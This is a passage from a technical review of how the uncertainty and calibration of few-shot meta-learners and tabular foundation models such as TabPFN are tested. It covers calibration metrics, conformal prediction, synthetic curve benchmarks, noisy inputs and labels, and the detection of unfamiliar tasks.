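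The method was tested with 10, 20 and 30 context examples on climate maps, school exam results and shop sales. On one climate dataset, each task was to predict a heat-moisture index within a region of 100 by 100 kilometres. The results below compare the method with a similar Gaussian process that is meta-trained on likelihood and has no correction step.

| Context examples | Squared error, calibrated | Squared error, uncorrected | ECE, calibrated | ECE, uncorrected |
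|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.229 | 0.111 | 0.139 |
| 20 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.140 |
| 30 | 0.069 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.144 |

The uncorrected process became much more accurate with more examples, but its calibration did not improve. A test that measured only accuracy, or used only one context size, would have missed this.

On the school data, most of the meta-learners had an ECE of about 0.06. With 30 queries per task, a perfectly calibrated learner would also average about 0.06, so they had almost no room to improve. On the other climate dataset, with 10 examples, a neural process had a lower ECE (0.086) than the new method (0.106).

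The comparison somewhat favours Iwata and Kumagai's method, because they trained it on nearly the same measure they used to score it. They also split each dataset's tasks at random into training and test sets, so the test tasks were familiar. A correction learned from earlier tasks may not suit a different kind of task.

### Calibration far from the context set

Hoffmann and Klein measured the calibration of their single-estimate learner and its Bayesian version at times near the context set and at times far from it.

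Hoffmann and Klein's simulation has ten disease stages and artificial brain images with a bright lesion that can grow or shrink. The learners trained on a 14-month period and received 10 to 20 observations of each patient from that period as context. Hoffmann and Klein tested them on 1,000 patients, within that period and up to about four and a half years outside it, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

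Within the period, both learners were right 78% of the time. Outside it, their accuracy fell to 14%, not much better than guessing among ten stages. The single-estimate learner's ECE outside the period was 0.64, as expected from the theorem about ReLU networks, while the Bayesian version's was 0.39. If both learners were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence outside the period was about 78% for the single-estimate learner and 53% for the Bayesian version.

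The Bayesian layer also improved the Brier score, from 1.44 to 1.15. This is still worse than the 0.90 that a learner would score by giving each of the ten stages a probability of 10%.

The test on real patients used brain scans from a long-running Alzheimer's study, with three stages: healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's disease. The learners trained on 942 observations of 242 people from the study's first phase (2005–2008). The later test sets contain new scans of people who took part in that phase. Each pair of figures in the table lists the single-estimate learner first and the Bayesian learner second.

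| Test scans | Observations | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 257 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| 2016–2022 | 92 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| 2023–2025 | 11 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.79 |

The ECE fell on both sets of later scans, but the Brier score and the NLL barely changed. If the Bayesian layer had made the probabilities much more realistic, these proper scores should have improved too.

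The samples are also very small. With 11 observations, a different diagnosis for one patient could change either ECE by up to 0.09, which is almost the whole difference between the learners. With 92 predictions spread evenly over eight bins, even a perfectly calibrated learner would have an ECE of roughly 0.1. Hoffmann and Klein also set the prior variance partly with out-of-sample data, so the test was not completely independent of the method.

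The later scans have better Brier scores and NLLs than the first-phase scans, even though their F1 score, a measure of classification quality that here gives each stage equal weight, is lower (27% against 51%). This is probably because one stage dominates the later samples, which makes it easy to assign most patients a high probability of the right stage. Even proper scores are therefore hard to compare between groups with different mixes of outcomes.

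The Bayesian layer made a clearer difference for a network that predicted the stage from the current scan alone. On the 2016–2022 scans, it lowered the ECE from 0.52 to 0.38 and the NLL from 1.51 to 1.18. Using the patient's history helped more than the Bayesian layer did, since the single-estimate meta-learner, which used that history, already had an ECE of 0.22.

### Tabular models

Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN 2.5 with an ordinary Gaussian process on numerical predictions. They used six artificial functions with 4 to 40 inputs, and trained on either 10 or 40 examples per input. The noise was 0.5% or 5% of the function's standard deviation. Each test covered 5,000 points, and they report medians over 20 training sets. Both models ran with default settings.

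Their uncertainty measure is the interval score. For a 95% interval from L to U, it is

(U − L) + 40 × (distance of the true value outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. An interval of width 4 scores 4 if it contains the true value, and 24 if the true value lies 0.5 outside, because the miss adds a penalty of 20. Johnson and colleagues report the width and the penalty separately, which helps show whether the intervals are too narrow. If the intervals are correct and the errors are bell-shaped, the penalty should make up about 16% of the total. A much larger share suggests overconfidence, and a much smaller one suggests excessive caution.

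The table shows some of the results. Those for the artificial functions are at the lower noise level. Elevators is one of two real datasets in the study. All figures are relative to the standard deviation of the outputs.

| Problem | Examples | Gaussian process: error | Width + penalty | TabPFN: error | Width + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling | 40 | 0.174 | 0.044 + 1.523 | 0.419 | 0.655 + 0.001 |
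| Buckling | 160 | 0.016 | 0.025 + 0.031 | 0.097 | 0.153 + 0.002 |
| Griewank | 100 | 0.011 | 0.111 + 0.000 | 0.512 | 2.270 + 0.190 |
| Rosenbrock | 400 | 0.337 | 1.194 + 0.394 | 0.105 | 0.467 + 0.033 |
| Elevators | 180 | 0.381 | 1.292 + 0.768 | 0.336 | 1.274 + 0.317 |

The first row is the closest to a few-shot task. The Gaussian process was more accurate than TabPFN but far too confident, with penalties making up 97% of its score. TabPFN's predictions were less accurate, but its intervals were wide enough to contain nearly all the true values. With 160 examples, the Gaussian process had the better score.

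Neither model won overall. The Gaussian process did best where its smoothness assumption suited the function, as on Griewank, and changing that assumption greatly improved its results on Rosenbrock. In the artificial examples above, TabPFN's intervals were too wide, which is usually safer than too narrow. But Johnson and colleagues did not grade the problems by their distance from TabPFN's training tables, so their results can't show whether its intervals widen on less familiar tasks.

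#### Tests against known risks

Real data record whether a patient died but not the patient's true risk of dying. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, therefore simulated patients whose true risks were known. Ebrahim compared TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 with a form of logistic regression designed for small samples, and registered the analysis plan before running the main simulation.

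One measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 if its predictions are too extreme. With 200 patients, 10% of whom had the event, the median slope was 0.72 to 0.75 for the regression, 0.83 to 0.85 for TabICLv2 and 1.02 to 1.19 for TabPFN-3.5. So TabPFN-3.5 did not show the overconfidence that small samples usually cause, and was slightly underconfident.

Calibration was better on average over many samples than in individual samples. Even with 3,000 patients and event rates of 10% or 30%, only 63% to 83% of samples gave well-calibrated predictions with TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 or the regression. For TabICLv2, the share was 8% to 39%. Much of this shortfall seems to come from a default setting that makes its probabilities more extreme. At an event rate of 10%, switching the setting off raised the share from 8–13% to 62–71%.

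Ebrahim also tested the models on real patients from populations with different event rates, which is a kind of unfamiliar task. In one case, 80% of the patients in the development data died or became dependent, compared with 55% in the test data. Every model predicted risks that were far too high. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.20 to 0.22, and recalibrating on 500 local patients reduced it to between 0.014 and 0.023.

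A few-shot learner has fewer than 500 local examples. In the simulations, where the population had not changed, recalibrating on 100 patients usually made calibration worse. In one scenario with TabPFN-3.5, the average distance between predicted and true risk rose from 0.015 to 0.035.

Other studies also found good calibration on familiar data, with exceptions. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN to features that other networks had extracted from images, text and audio. Across 22,820 tests, it had the best average rank on both ECE and NLL. The competing methods matched its ECE after a standard correction of their confidence, but still had worse NLLs and lower accuracy. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, TabPFN-3 was best at ranking borrowers by risk but consistently underestimated the average default rate, so a lender that set its interest rates from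 those probabilities would charge too little.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction provides a coverage guarantee that doesn't require the model to be calibrated. The basic method starts with n labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each, it calculates a score for how badly the true label fits the model's prediction, such as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, in increasing order. The prediction for a new case is the set of all labels whose scores don't exceed the threshold.

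The guarantee requires the examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets.

With too few examples, the prediction sets become useless. For 90% coverage with n = 5, the required position is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which rounds up to 6. There are only five scores, so the method has to include every possible label. To avoid this, it needs at least 9 examples for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

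Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, get round this limit by borrowing data from earlier tasks:

1. On one group of earlier tasks, they train a few-shot model that scores candidate labels, and a second network that predicts the right threshold for a task from its context set.
2. On a second group, they measure how often the correct labels fall below the predicted thresholds. They then find the smallest constant that, when added to every threshold, brings the average up to the target. The calculation includes one imaginary extra task with no coverage at all, as a safety margin.
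3. For a new task, they predict the threshold from the context set, add the constant and return every label that scores below the result.

On images with ten classes and 16 examples per class, with a target of 95% coverage, the standard method returned all ten classes every time. The new method returned 3.8 on average and still covered the true class 95% of the time. On a language task, identifying the relation between two things named in a sentence, the new method reduced the sets from 10 labels to 1.65. For predictions of molecules' chemical activity, the standard intervals were infinitely wide and the new ones were finite.

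The guarantee applies to the average over tasks, so 95% coverage could mean 100% on nine tasks out of ten and 50% on the tenth. This is the pooling problem again. Fisch and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target on every task as the context set grows, if the threshold predictor becomes accurate, but a few-shot learner has only a small context set.

A similar gap exists within a single task. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no method can use a finite sample to guarantee exact coverage for every input. Researchers can still look for groups with poor coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to predict the probability of coverage for each case. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025)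 provides software for such checks.

#### When the new task is not exchangeable

The method of Fisch and colleagues requires the new task to be exchangeable with the earlier ones. A parabola is not exchangeable with earlier tasks that were all sine waves. The constant from the second step corrects for the threshold errors that occur on sine waves, and the errors on a parabola may be much larger. The guarantee therefore fails on unfamiliar tasks, where users most need it. For example, if the prediction errors follow a bell curve and are twice as large as the threshold allows for, a nominal 90% interval covers only 59% of the true values.

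The standard method avoids this problem when it uses only the new task's examples. It requires those examples and the query to be exchangeable, but assumes nothing about earlier tasks. Meta-training can still supply the model that scores the labels. That model will fit an unfamiliar task badly, so the prediction sets tend to grow, as they should, while the coverage guarantee still holds.

Using a small context set efficiently requires full conformal prediction, which fits the model and sets the threshold on the same examples. This normally means retraining the model for every candidate label. Deng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*, train a transformer that simulates the retrained models from the examples in its context. The transformer's output does not depend on the order of the examples, which preserves the coverage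 guarantee, and its training objective favours small prediction sets.

Even with faster computation, the number of examples limits the coverage that any such method can guarantee. With five context points, the highest guarantee possible without including every label is 5/6, or about 83%. Exchangeability can also fail within a task. In Hoffmann and Klein's study, for example, a threshold based on a patient's early scans would not guarantee coverage for much later ones.

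## Tests on synthetic functions and noisy data

On real data, a tester usually sees one outcome per query and cannot tell whether an error came from noise or from a badly estimated function. Researchers therefore tend to test a few-shot learner first on synthetic functions. A program draws a random curve and adds noise to it, so the tester knows the curve's true value at every input and the exact noise variance. For some kinds of function, the tester can also calculate the ideal predictive distribution and compare its variance with the learner's. New tasks are easy to generate, so the tester can use a large sample of them.

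### The sine-and-line test

Finn and colleagues tested PLATIPUS, their version of MAML that samples several adapted models, on curve-fitting tasks. Half of the tasks were sine waves with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π. The other half were straight lines with a slope and an intercept between −3 and 3. Inputs ranged from −5 to 5, and every label had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. PLATIPUS received five points from a new curve, and the researchers plotted ten of the functions it sampled.

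If the uncertainty estimates work, the sampled functions should agree near the context points, differ more where there are none, and become more similar as points are added. Each function should also look like a wave or a line, because meta-training used only those. The plots showed all of this. The spread shrank with extra points even though meta-training had always used five context points.

In a companion classification test, each task had a hidden circle in a square, and the learner received one point inside the circle. PLATIPUS sampled roughly circular boundaries of many sizes and positions, while MAML produced one circle of average size.

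This evidence consists mostly of plots of a few tasks. A plot can show that the spread grows away from the data, but a band half as wide as it should be looks much the same as a correct one. The only error figures for the curves come from a test in which PLATIPUS selected extra points by their variance.

For these functions, the correct width is easy to calculate. Suppose the learner already knows that the curve is a line, and its five points lie at −5, −4.5, −4, −3.5 and −3. If we ignore the limits on slope and intercept, which matter little here, the ideal predictive variance at x is

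0.09 × (1 + 1/5 + (x + 4)²/2.5)

The standard deviation is 0.33 in the middle of the points and 1.74 at x = 5. If the five points were spread evenly from −5 to 5, it would be 0.38 there.

There is no such simple formula when the learner doesn't know whether the curve is a wave or a line. But each family has only two unknown numbers, so a program can try a fine grid of values, weight each candidate by how well it fits the context set, and average the predictions. The result is almost exact, and comparing the sampled functions with it would give a numerical measure of what the plots show.

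### A stricter version

A stricter test on the same functions would start from a standard setting (five points, noise of 0.3, sines and lines) and change one thing at a time.

| What changes | Possible settings | What a good learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the context points | 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 | Widens where the ideal prediction widens |
| Number of context points | 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 | Narrows towards the noise variance of 0.09, but not below it |
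| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 | Widens as the noise grows |
| Function family | Parabolas, steps, waves with another wavelength | Widens enough to keep its coverage |

For each setting, the tester draws 1,000 new functions and records the average predictive variance, the average squared error and the coverage of the 90% intervals. The average squared error against the noisy labels should equal the average predictive variance. If it is four times as large, the predicted standard deviation is half of what it should be. If the learner reports its knowledge uncertainty separately, the tester can also check whether that part matches the average squared error against the noise-free curve, as it should.

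Prediction errors at different queries on the same function are correlated, so the sample size is the number of functions, not the number of queries. With 1,000 functions and one query each, the measured coverage is usually within two percentage points of the true coverage.

The distance test should compare the learner's variance with the ideal variance, because a few points can determine a whole sine wave. In the noise test, even an ideal learner will not widen its predictions for a noisier task if it was meta-trained only with noise of 0.3. This test is best run on two learners, one meta-trained with fixed noise and one with varied noise.

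In the last row, error and coverage are the only criteria, because the learner's prior doesn't contain parabolas.

### Comparing a learner with the ideal prediction

Tests that compare a learner's predictions with exact ideal ones usually use functions drawn from Gaussian processes, and prior-fitted networks (PFNs) match the ideal predictions almost perfectly. But these functions are simpler than most real data, and for more complicated ones the tester has to approximate the ideal prediction by sampling.

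Hülskamp and colleagues computed reference predictions for their small random neural networks, which had four inputs. For every task, they ran 24 separate sampling chains and averaged the chains' predictions. Each chain took 60,000 steps through the possible network weights and spent most of them on weights that fitted the context set. Using more than about twelve chains hardly changed the accuracy of the average.

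The PFN's small remaining error was concentrated on a few inputs. 10% of the inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total divergence with 64 context rows, and for over 80% with 1,024 rows or more. Most of these inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes. The sampling chains also disagreed most there, so part of the divergence could be error in the reference. Such error probably doesn't explain all of the divergence, because with 4,096 rows the PFN was 5.5 times as far from the reference as a typical single chain was.

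A calibration test would not have detected this gap. With 64 or more rows, the PFN's calibration slope was within 0.03 of the ideal value of 1, because its predictions deviated from the ideal ones in both directions and these errors cancelled out.

The gap was largest at context sizes that were rare in training. These were small contexts when the researchers drew table sizes evenly between 16 and 4,608 rows, and large contexts when they favoured small tables. A PFN meant for five examples should therefore train on many tables with about five examples.

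Hülskamp and colleagues then multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3, so that many of them fell outside the usual training range. The labels still came from the same random networks, so the ideal prediction stayed well defined and the sampler could still approximate it. Few tests of unfamiliar inputs have such a reference. The PFN's disadvantage in negative log-likelihood (NLL) grew with the scaling factor at every context size from 64 rows up. The NLL doesn't show whether the PFN's predictions were too narrow or in the wrong place.

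In a version with numerical labels and varied noise, the gap between the PFN and the sampled reference at medium context sizes came almost entirely from tasks with little noise. The PFN found the true function more slowly than the sampler, but its predictions were wider, which is the safer kind of error. With the largest contexts, the PFN did better than the reference, whose combined chains had become too spread out. A sampled reference is an approximation, so testers should check it too.

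#### Averaging several networks

More training or a larger model removes only part of the disagreement between PFNs trained in the same way. In one series of small TabICLv2 models, the share of cases in which two copies chose different classes fell from 9.1% to 7.6% as the number of training tables grew beyond about 10,000. Increasing the model size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters lowered this share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

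Averaging the predictions of four or eight networks improved log scores on 30 real classification datasets by 1.7–3.1% over the average member with 1,000 context rows, and by 1.8–2.7% with 10,000. These gains were far larger than in training. A group of networks of one size did about as well as a single network of the next size up. Hülskamp and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, training one network and sampling weights close to its own. It improved log scores by 0.2–2.5% with 1,000 rows but did not improve them with 10,000.

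These gains are modest and take several times the computation. But a user can measure the disagreement on a new task without labels, before any outcomes are known.

### Noisy labels

Noisier labels should widen a prediction, because a new measurement at the query will scatter more and the context points locate the curve less precisely. In the example with five points on a line, doubling the standard deviation of the noise doubles the ideal standard deviation of the prediction at every query.

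This assumes a known noise level, which is hard to estimate from five points. Fitting the amplitude and phase of a sine wave leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the noise variance, and that estimate is typically off by about 80%. A few-shot learner therefore has to rely heavily on the noise levels in its meta-training data.

An early test of this behaviour comes from Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Evidential Conditional Neural Processes*. Their version of a conditional neural process outputs four numbers for each query, γ, v, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The prediction is γ, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

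noise = β/(α − 1)

knowledge = β/(v(α − 1))

The number v acts as a count of the evidence about the mean. With α = 3, β = 0.5 and v = 4, the noise variance is 0.25 and the knowledge variance is 0.0625. If v rises to 40, the knowledge variance falls to about 0.006, but the noise variance doesn't change.

Pandey and Yu meta-trained this network on clean curves and then added random noise to the context labels of 2,000 test tasks. The network's errors and its estimate of the noise variance both grew as the noise increased, on sine waves and on curves from a Gaussian process. The estimate therefore moved in the right direction, but this is weaker evidence than if it had matched the amount of noise added.

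The test also doesn't show that the network separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. Pandey and Yu describe adding noise only to the context set. If the query values were clean, the extra error came from not knowing the curve. That is knowledge uncertainty, so an ideal learner would have raised its estimate of it.

They also trained on inputs between −5 and 5 and tested on inputs between 5 and 10. Their network and an ordinary conditional neural process both predicted badly on the new range, but only their network's predictions had high knowledge uncertainty. Their training loss encourages this directly with a penalty equal to v times the distance from the query to the nearest context point. The penalty is a sensible safeguard, though too cautious where a known pattern continues.

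Noise in the meta-training tasks is a separate problem. When Pandey and Yu shifted one query label in every training task by up to 20 units, the ordinary neural process became much less accurate on clean test tasks, while their model was almost unaffected. Their model's predictive distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a single extreme label has less influence on training.

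### Noisy inputs

Inputs can be noisy too, for instance when a sensor misreports the temperature or a device records the wrong position. *DnNP* (2026) works out how much this should widen a prediction. If the recorded input leaves the true input uncertain with variance τ², and the function has slope f′ at that point, the predictive variance is approximately

σ² + (f′)²τ²

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Suppose the curve is y = 3 sin x, the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the input is uncertain by 0.2. At a peak the slope is zero, and the standard deviation stays at about 0.3. Where the curve crosses zero the slope is 3, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.45, a standard deviation of 0.67. A learner that widened its predictions equally everywhere would be wrong in both places.

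*DnNP* also proves that a neural process with a fixed noise variance cannot make up for input noise, however good its mean prediction is. At the steep point in this example, its average NLL would be at least 1.2 worse than the ideal. The proof doesn't cover networks that output their own variance for each query, which could in principle learn to predict a larger variance where the function is steep.

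The proposed remedy adds a small network in front of a neural process to turn each recorded input into a distribution over the true input. The model repeatedly draws an input from this distribution and makes a prediction for it, which gives a spread of predictions. The user has to supply the size of the input noise, but a rough estimate is enough. When the noise's true standard deviation was 0.3 and the assumed one ranged from 0.15 to 0.6, the typical error stayed between 0.36 and 0.41.

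On curves drawn from a Gaussian process, the new model had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than an ordinary neural process at all five noise levels tested. The table shows some results on other data. "Error" is the root mean squared error.

| Data | NLL, ordinary | NLL, new | Error, ordinary | Error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, input noise 0.001 | −0.035 | −0.062 | 0.243 | 0.148 |
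| Handwritten digits, input noise 0.1 | −0.040 | −0.065 | 0.233 | 0.134 |
| Air pollution, with humidity | 1.098 | 0.296 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| Air pressure, with humidity | −1.091 | −1.229 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Air pressure, with temperature | −1.240 | −1.239 | 0.052 | 0.036 |

In the digit tests, the model is given 100 pixels with slightly wrong positions and has to fill in the rest of the image. The noise in the first row is 0.001, which moves a pixel by about a fiftieth of its width and should make no practical difference. Yet the ordinary model's error was 0.243, compared with 0.141 when it trained on exact positions. Something other than the noise must have raised the error, so the digit results probably overstate the benefit of modelling noisy inputs.

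The more realistic pollution test used 34 sensors in a Massachusetts town and took the size of the input noise from the manufacturer's specifications. Both the NLL and the error improved for all three combinations of inputs. For air pressure in California, the error always improved but the NLL did not. None of these scores separates better predictions from better variances. Coverage at each noise level would show more directly whether the variance rises by the right amount.

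### Separating noise from missing knowledge

Many networks output only the total uncertainty. In the earlier example with one unknown weight, the predictive variance at φ = 1 was 0.45, of which 0.2 came from not knowing the weight and 0.25 from noise. Such a network would output the same 0.45 if the weight were known exactly and the noise variance were 0.45. Its user can separate the two sources of variance by checking how its predictions change when the context set changes.

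#### Simulating future data

One way is to let the network continue its own dataset. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, do this with TabPFN:

1. Choose the features of an existing row at random.
2. Draw a label for them from TabPFN's predictive distribution, given all the rows so far.
3. Add the new row to the table, and repeat steps 1 and 2 about 500 times.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a straight line, to the completed table and record its coefficients.
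5. Start again from the original data to obtain another set of coefficients.

Noise averages out over hundreds of simulated rows, but a wrong belief about the function persists because each new label depends on the earlier ones. The spread of the coefficients between continuations therefore measures knowledge uncertainty. In the one-weight example, the average of 500 simulated labels at φ = 1 would vary between continuations with a variance of 0.2 + 0.25/500 = 0.2005.

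For a Bayesian learner, adding simulated labels does not change its predictions on average. TabPFN appears to violate this rule slightly, so there is no proof that the procedure converges. Ng and colleagues check whether the coefficients stop drifting as the simulated table grows, whether their spread shrinks with more real data, and whether a region that contains 95% of the simulated coefficients contains the true ones at least 95% of the time.

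The third check can be done exactly only on synthetic functions, because their true coefficients are known. With 20 examples of a linear function with ten features, TabMGP's coverage was 99–100%, compared with 46–66% for resampling the existing rows without TabPFN. On four synthetic classification problems with 100 examples each, TabMGP's coverage was 78–91%, so it was overconfident. It is also slow, taking 70 to 200 seconds per continuation on a graphics card.

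#### Perturbing the labels

*TabCUQ* (Shi, Liu and Guo, 2026) measures how much an estimate would change with a different context set of the same size. Estimating this variation from random subsets or resampled copies of the context set gave the wrong answer for TabPFN. Shi and colleagues measured the true variation on noisy sine curves by drawing 100 fresh context sets of 300 points each. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws rows with replacement, gave a variance 1.64 times the true value on average. Smaller subsets gave 0.45 times the true value, even after an adjustment for their size.

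In the same test, the true value of the curve at one input was 0.736, but TabPFN's estimates from the 100 context sets averaged 0.566, which is 0.17 too low. No measure of how much the estimates vary can detect this bias, so an interval based only on their variation would often miss the true value.

TabCUQ keeps the features and changes the labels. It predicts each label from the other parts of the context set, randomly flips the sign of the prediction error, and adds that error back to the prediction. Repeating this produces many altered context sets, each with its own estimate. With s for the standard deviation of these estimates and r for the largest distance between any of them and the original estimate, the 95% interval is

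original estimate ± (1.96s + r)

The term r allows for systematic error. On seven real problems, average coverage was between 61% and 84% without r and between 97% and 100% with it. The reference values came from models fitted to much larger samples.

Some of that improvement comes from wider intervals. If the altered estimates follow a bell curve around the original one, the largest deviation among 100 of them is about 2.7s, which makes the interval 2.4 times as wide even without systematic error. Shi and colleagues prove that r is large enough for a simpler method, kernel regression, but have no such proof for TabPFN.

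#### Scaling the two parts separately

A group of classifiers already offers a rough separation, since each member's own doubt reflects noise and the disagreement between members reflects missing knowledge. Both can be wrong, and in opposite directions. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, correct them with two constants. If g is one member's score for a class and ḡ is the average score over the members, the corrected score is

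[ḡ + c₂(g − ḡ)] / c₁

The constant c₁ makes every member more or less confident, and c₂ increases or reduces their disagreement. The method uses the pair that gives the lowest NLL on a set of labelled examples.

Suppose two members each score two classes, and set c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3. On a familiar input, both members score the first class higher by 2, so the correction changes nothing and the group's confidence stays at 88%. On an unfamiliar input, the differences are 3 and 1. The correction changes them to 5 and −1, and the group's confidence falls from 84% to 63%. A single constant that lowered confidence this far on the unfamiliar input would also lower it on the familiar one.

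In tests on text classification, this reduced the NLL by up to 15% compared with existing methods. But the constants are chosen to improve the total prediction, so a better NLL doesn't prove that each part is correct. The models tested also weren't few-shot learners, which rarely have enough labelled examples to fit even two constants for a new task. The designer could fit the constants on earlier tasks instead, but they might not suit an unfamiliar one.

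### From curves to images, patients and robots

If a learner trained on sine waves stays confident when tested on a parabola, it has a fault that will probably matter on other tasks too. Passing this test is weaker evidence that its uncertainty will be reliable on real tasks, because they differ from synthetic functions in ways that affect the uncertainty.

Scores for single pixels can miss the structure of an image. In the digit tests in *DnNP*, the new model's NLL for individual pixels was almost the same with the smallest input noise (−0.062) as with the largest (−0.063), but the share of completed digits that were recognisable as the right number fell from 66% to 12%.

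Errors in patient data are often shared across patients, whereas synthetic tests usually add independent noise to each point. The DnNP model also assumes that real noise is independent. If a hospital's instrument reads too high for everyone, the context examples are consistent with one another and give no evidence that a learner's prediction should be wider. The true risk of an individual patient is also unknown, so testers cannot repeat most of the checks described here on patient data.

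Sometimes real data contain a known answer. Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of a job-training programme on what people had earned before it began. That effect must be zero. For one type of participant, TabPFN's estimates from 20 different context sets ranged from −676 to 952 dollars. A medical researcher could do the same with a measurement taken before treatment. This kind of test shows whether the intervals are wide enough when there is no effect, but not when there is one.

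A robot's predictions also depend on one another, because each movement starts where the previous one ended, but the tests on curves score each query separately. If each of 20 movements had an independent 90% chance of staying inside its predicted interval, the chance that all of them did would be 12%. Errors with a common cause would change that figure, so a test for robots has to score whole trajectories.

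## Testing whether a learner recognises an unfamiliar task

To measure calibration or coverage on an unfamiliar task, a tester needs the true answers. A user deciding whether to trust a learner doesn't have them yet, and needs a warning that depends only on the context set and the queries. Detection tests measure how well a learner's uncertainty can serve as that warning:

1. Draw many familiar tasks from the meta-training distribution and many unfamiliar tasks from somewhere else.
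2. Give the learner a context set from each task.
3. Compute one uncertainty score per task, such as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the context labels or the average predictive variance.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

### AUROC and detection rates

The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random unfamiliar task gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. If three familiar tasks score 1, 2 and 4 and three unfamiliar ones score 3, 5 and 6, the unfamiliar task has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the learner tends to be more uncertain on familiar tasks.

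The AUROC covers all possible alarm thresholds, but a user has to pick one. Many papers therefore also report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The tester sets the threshold so that, for example, 5% of familiar tasks score above it, then measures the share of unfamiliar tasks that also do. This share can be much lower than the AUROC. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92 but the detection rate is only 64%.

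Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar tasks are. If 10 tasks in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the same detector catches about six of them and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine is correct.

### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar queries

A familiar task can contain an unfamiliar query. Suppose a learner was meta-trained on sine waves with inputs between −5 and 5. If it receives five points from a new sine wave and a query at 40, only the query is unfamiliar. If the five points come from a parabola instead, the task is unfamiliar even when the query is at an ordinary position between two of them.

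The two problems also differ in their evidence. A detector can recognise an unfamiliar task from how the context labels relate to the inputs, but a new query has no label, so the detector can judge it only by its input. A score that works for one problem may therefore fail for the other. For example, the distance from a query to the context points is the same for a sine wave and a parabola measured at the same positions.

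### Sine waves, lines and parabolas

The comparison by Park and colleagues, mentioned at the start, used three families of curves:

- sine waves with varying amplitude and phase, all shifted up by 1;
- straight lines through the origin, with slopes between −1 and 1;
- parabolas of the form a(x − φ)² + 0.5, with a between −0.2 and 0.2 and φ between −2 and 2.

Lines and parabolas were unfamiliar to learners trained only on sine waves. For learners trained on both sine waves and lines, only parabolas were unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC with five and ten context points.

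| Learner | Trained on sines | Trained on sines and lines |
|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.994 / 1.000 |
| Conditional neural process | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.509 / 0.511 |
| Transformer neural process | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.522 / 0.534 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.820 / 0.944 | 0.668 / 0.836 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.671 / 0.847 | 0.528 / 0.579 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 0.253 / 0.471 | 0.195 / 0.423 |

When meta-trained on sine waves alone, the transformer and conditional neural processes both appear to be excellent detectors of unfamiliar tasks. Once meta-training also includes lines, the transformer neural process fails in the same way as the conditional one, and five more context points barely help either.

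LUMA scores a task by the joint negative log-likelihood (NLL) of its context labels. When the training tasks fall into two groups, such as sines and lines, LUMA has a prior for each group and averages the probabilities that the two priors give to the labels. If the NLL is 60 under the sine prior and 5 under the line prior, the combined NLL is 5.7, so the task looks familiar. A parabola fits neither prior, so it gets a high score and looks unfamiliar.

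Park and colleagues attribute the neural processes' failure to their encoders, which map the whole context set to a single representation. They argue that this makes it hard to tell an unfamiliar task from a familiar task of another group. This explanation may be right for the conditional neural process, but it is less convincing for the transformer version, which failed just as badly even though it can weight each context point separately for every query.

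Part of LUMA's lead may also come from using a better score rather than from being a better learner. Neural processes can approximate LUMA's score one label at a time, but the test may have scored them only by the width of their predictions.

#### How hard the test was

Park and colleagues found that their own method, LUMA, performed best, but under conditions that suited it. They gave it the exact noise level and the correct number of groups, which a user would rarely know. The noise was also very small, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

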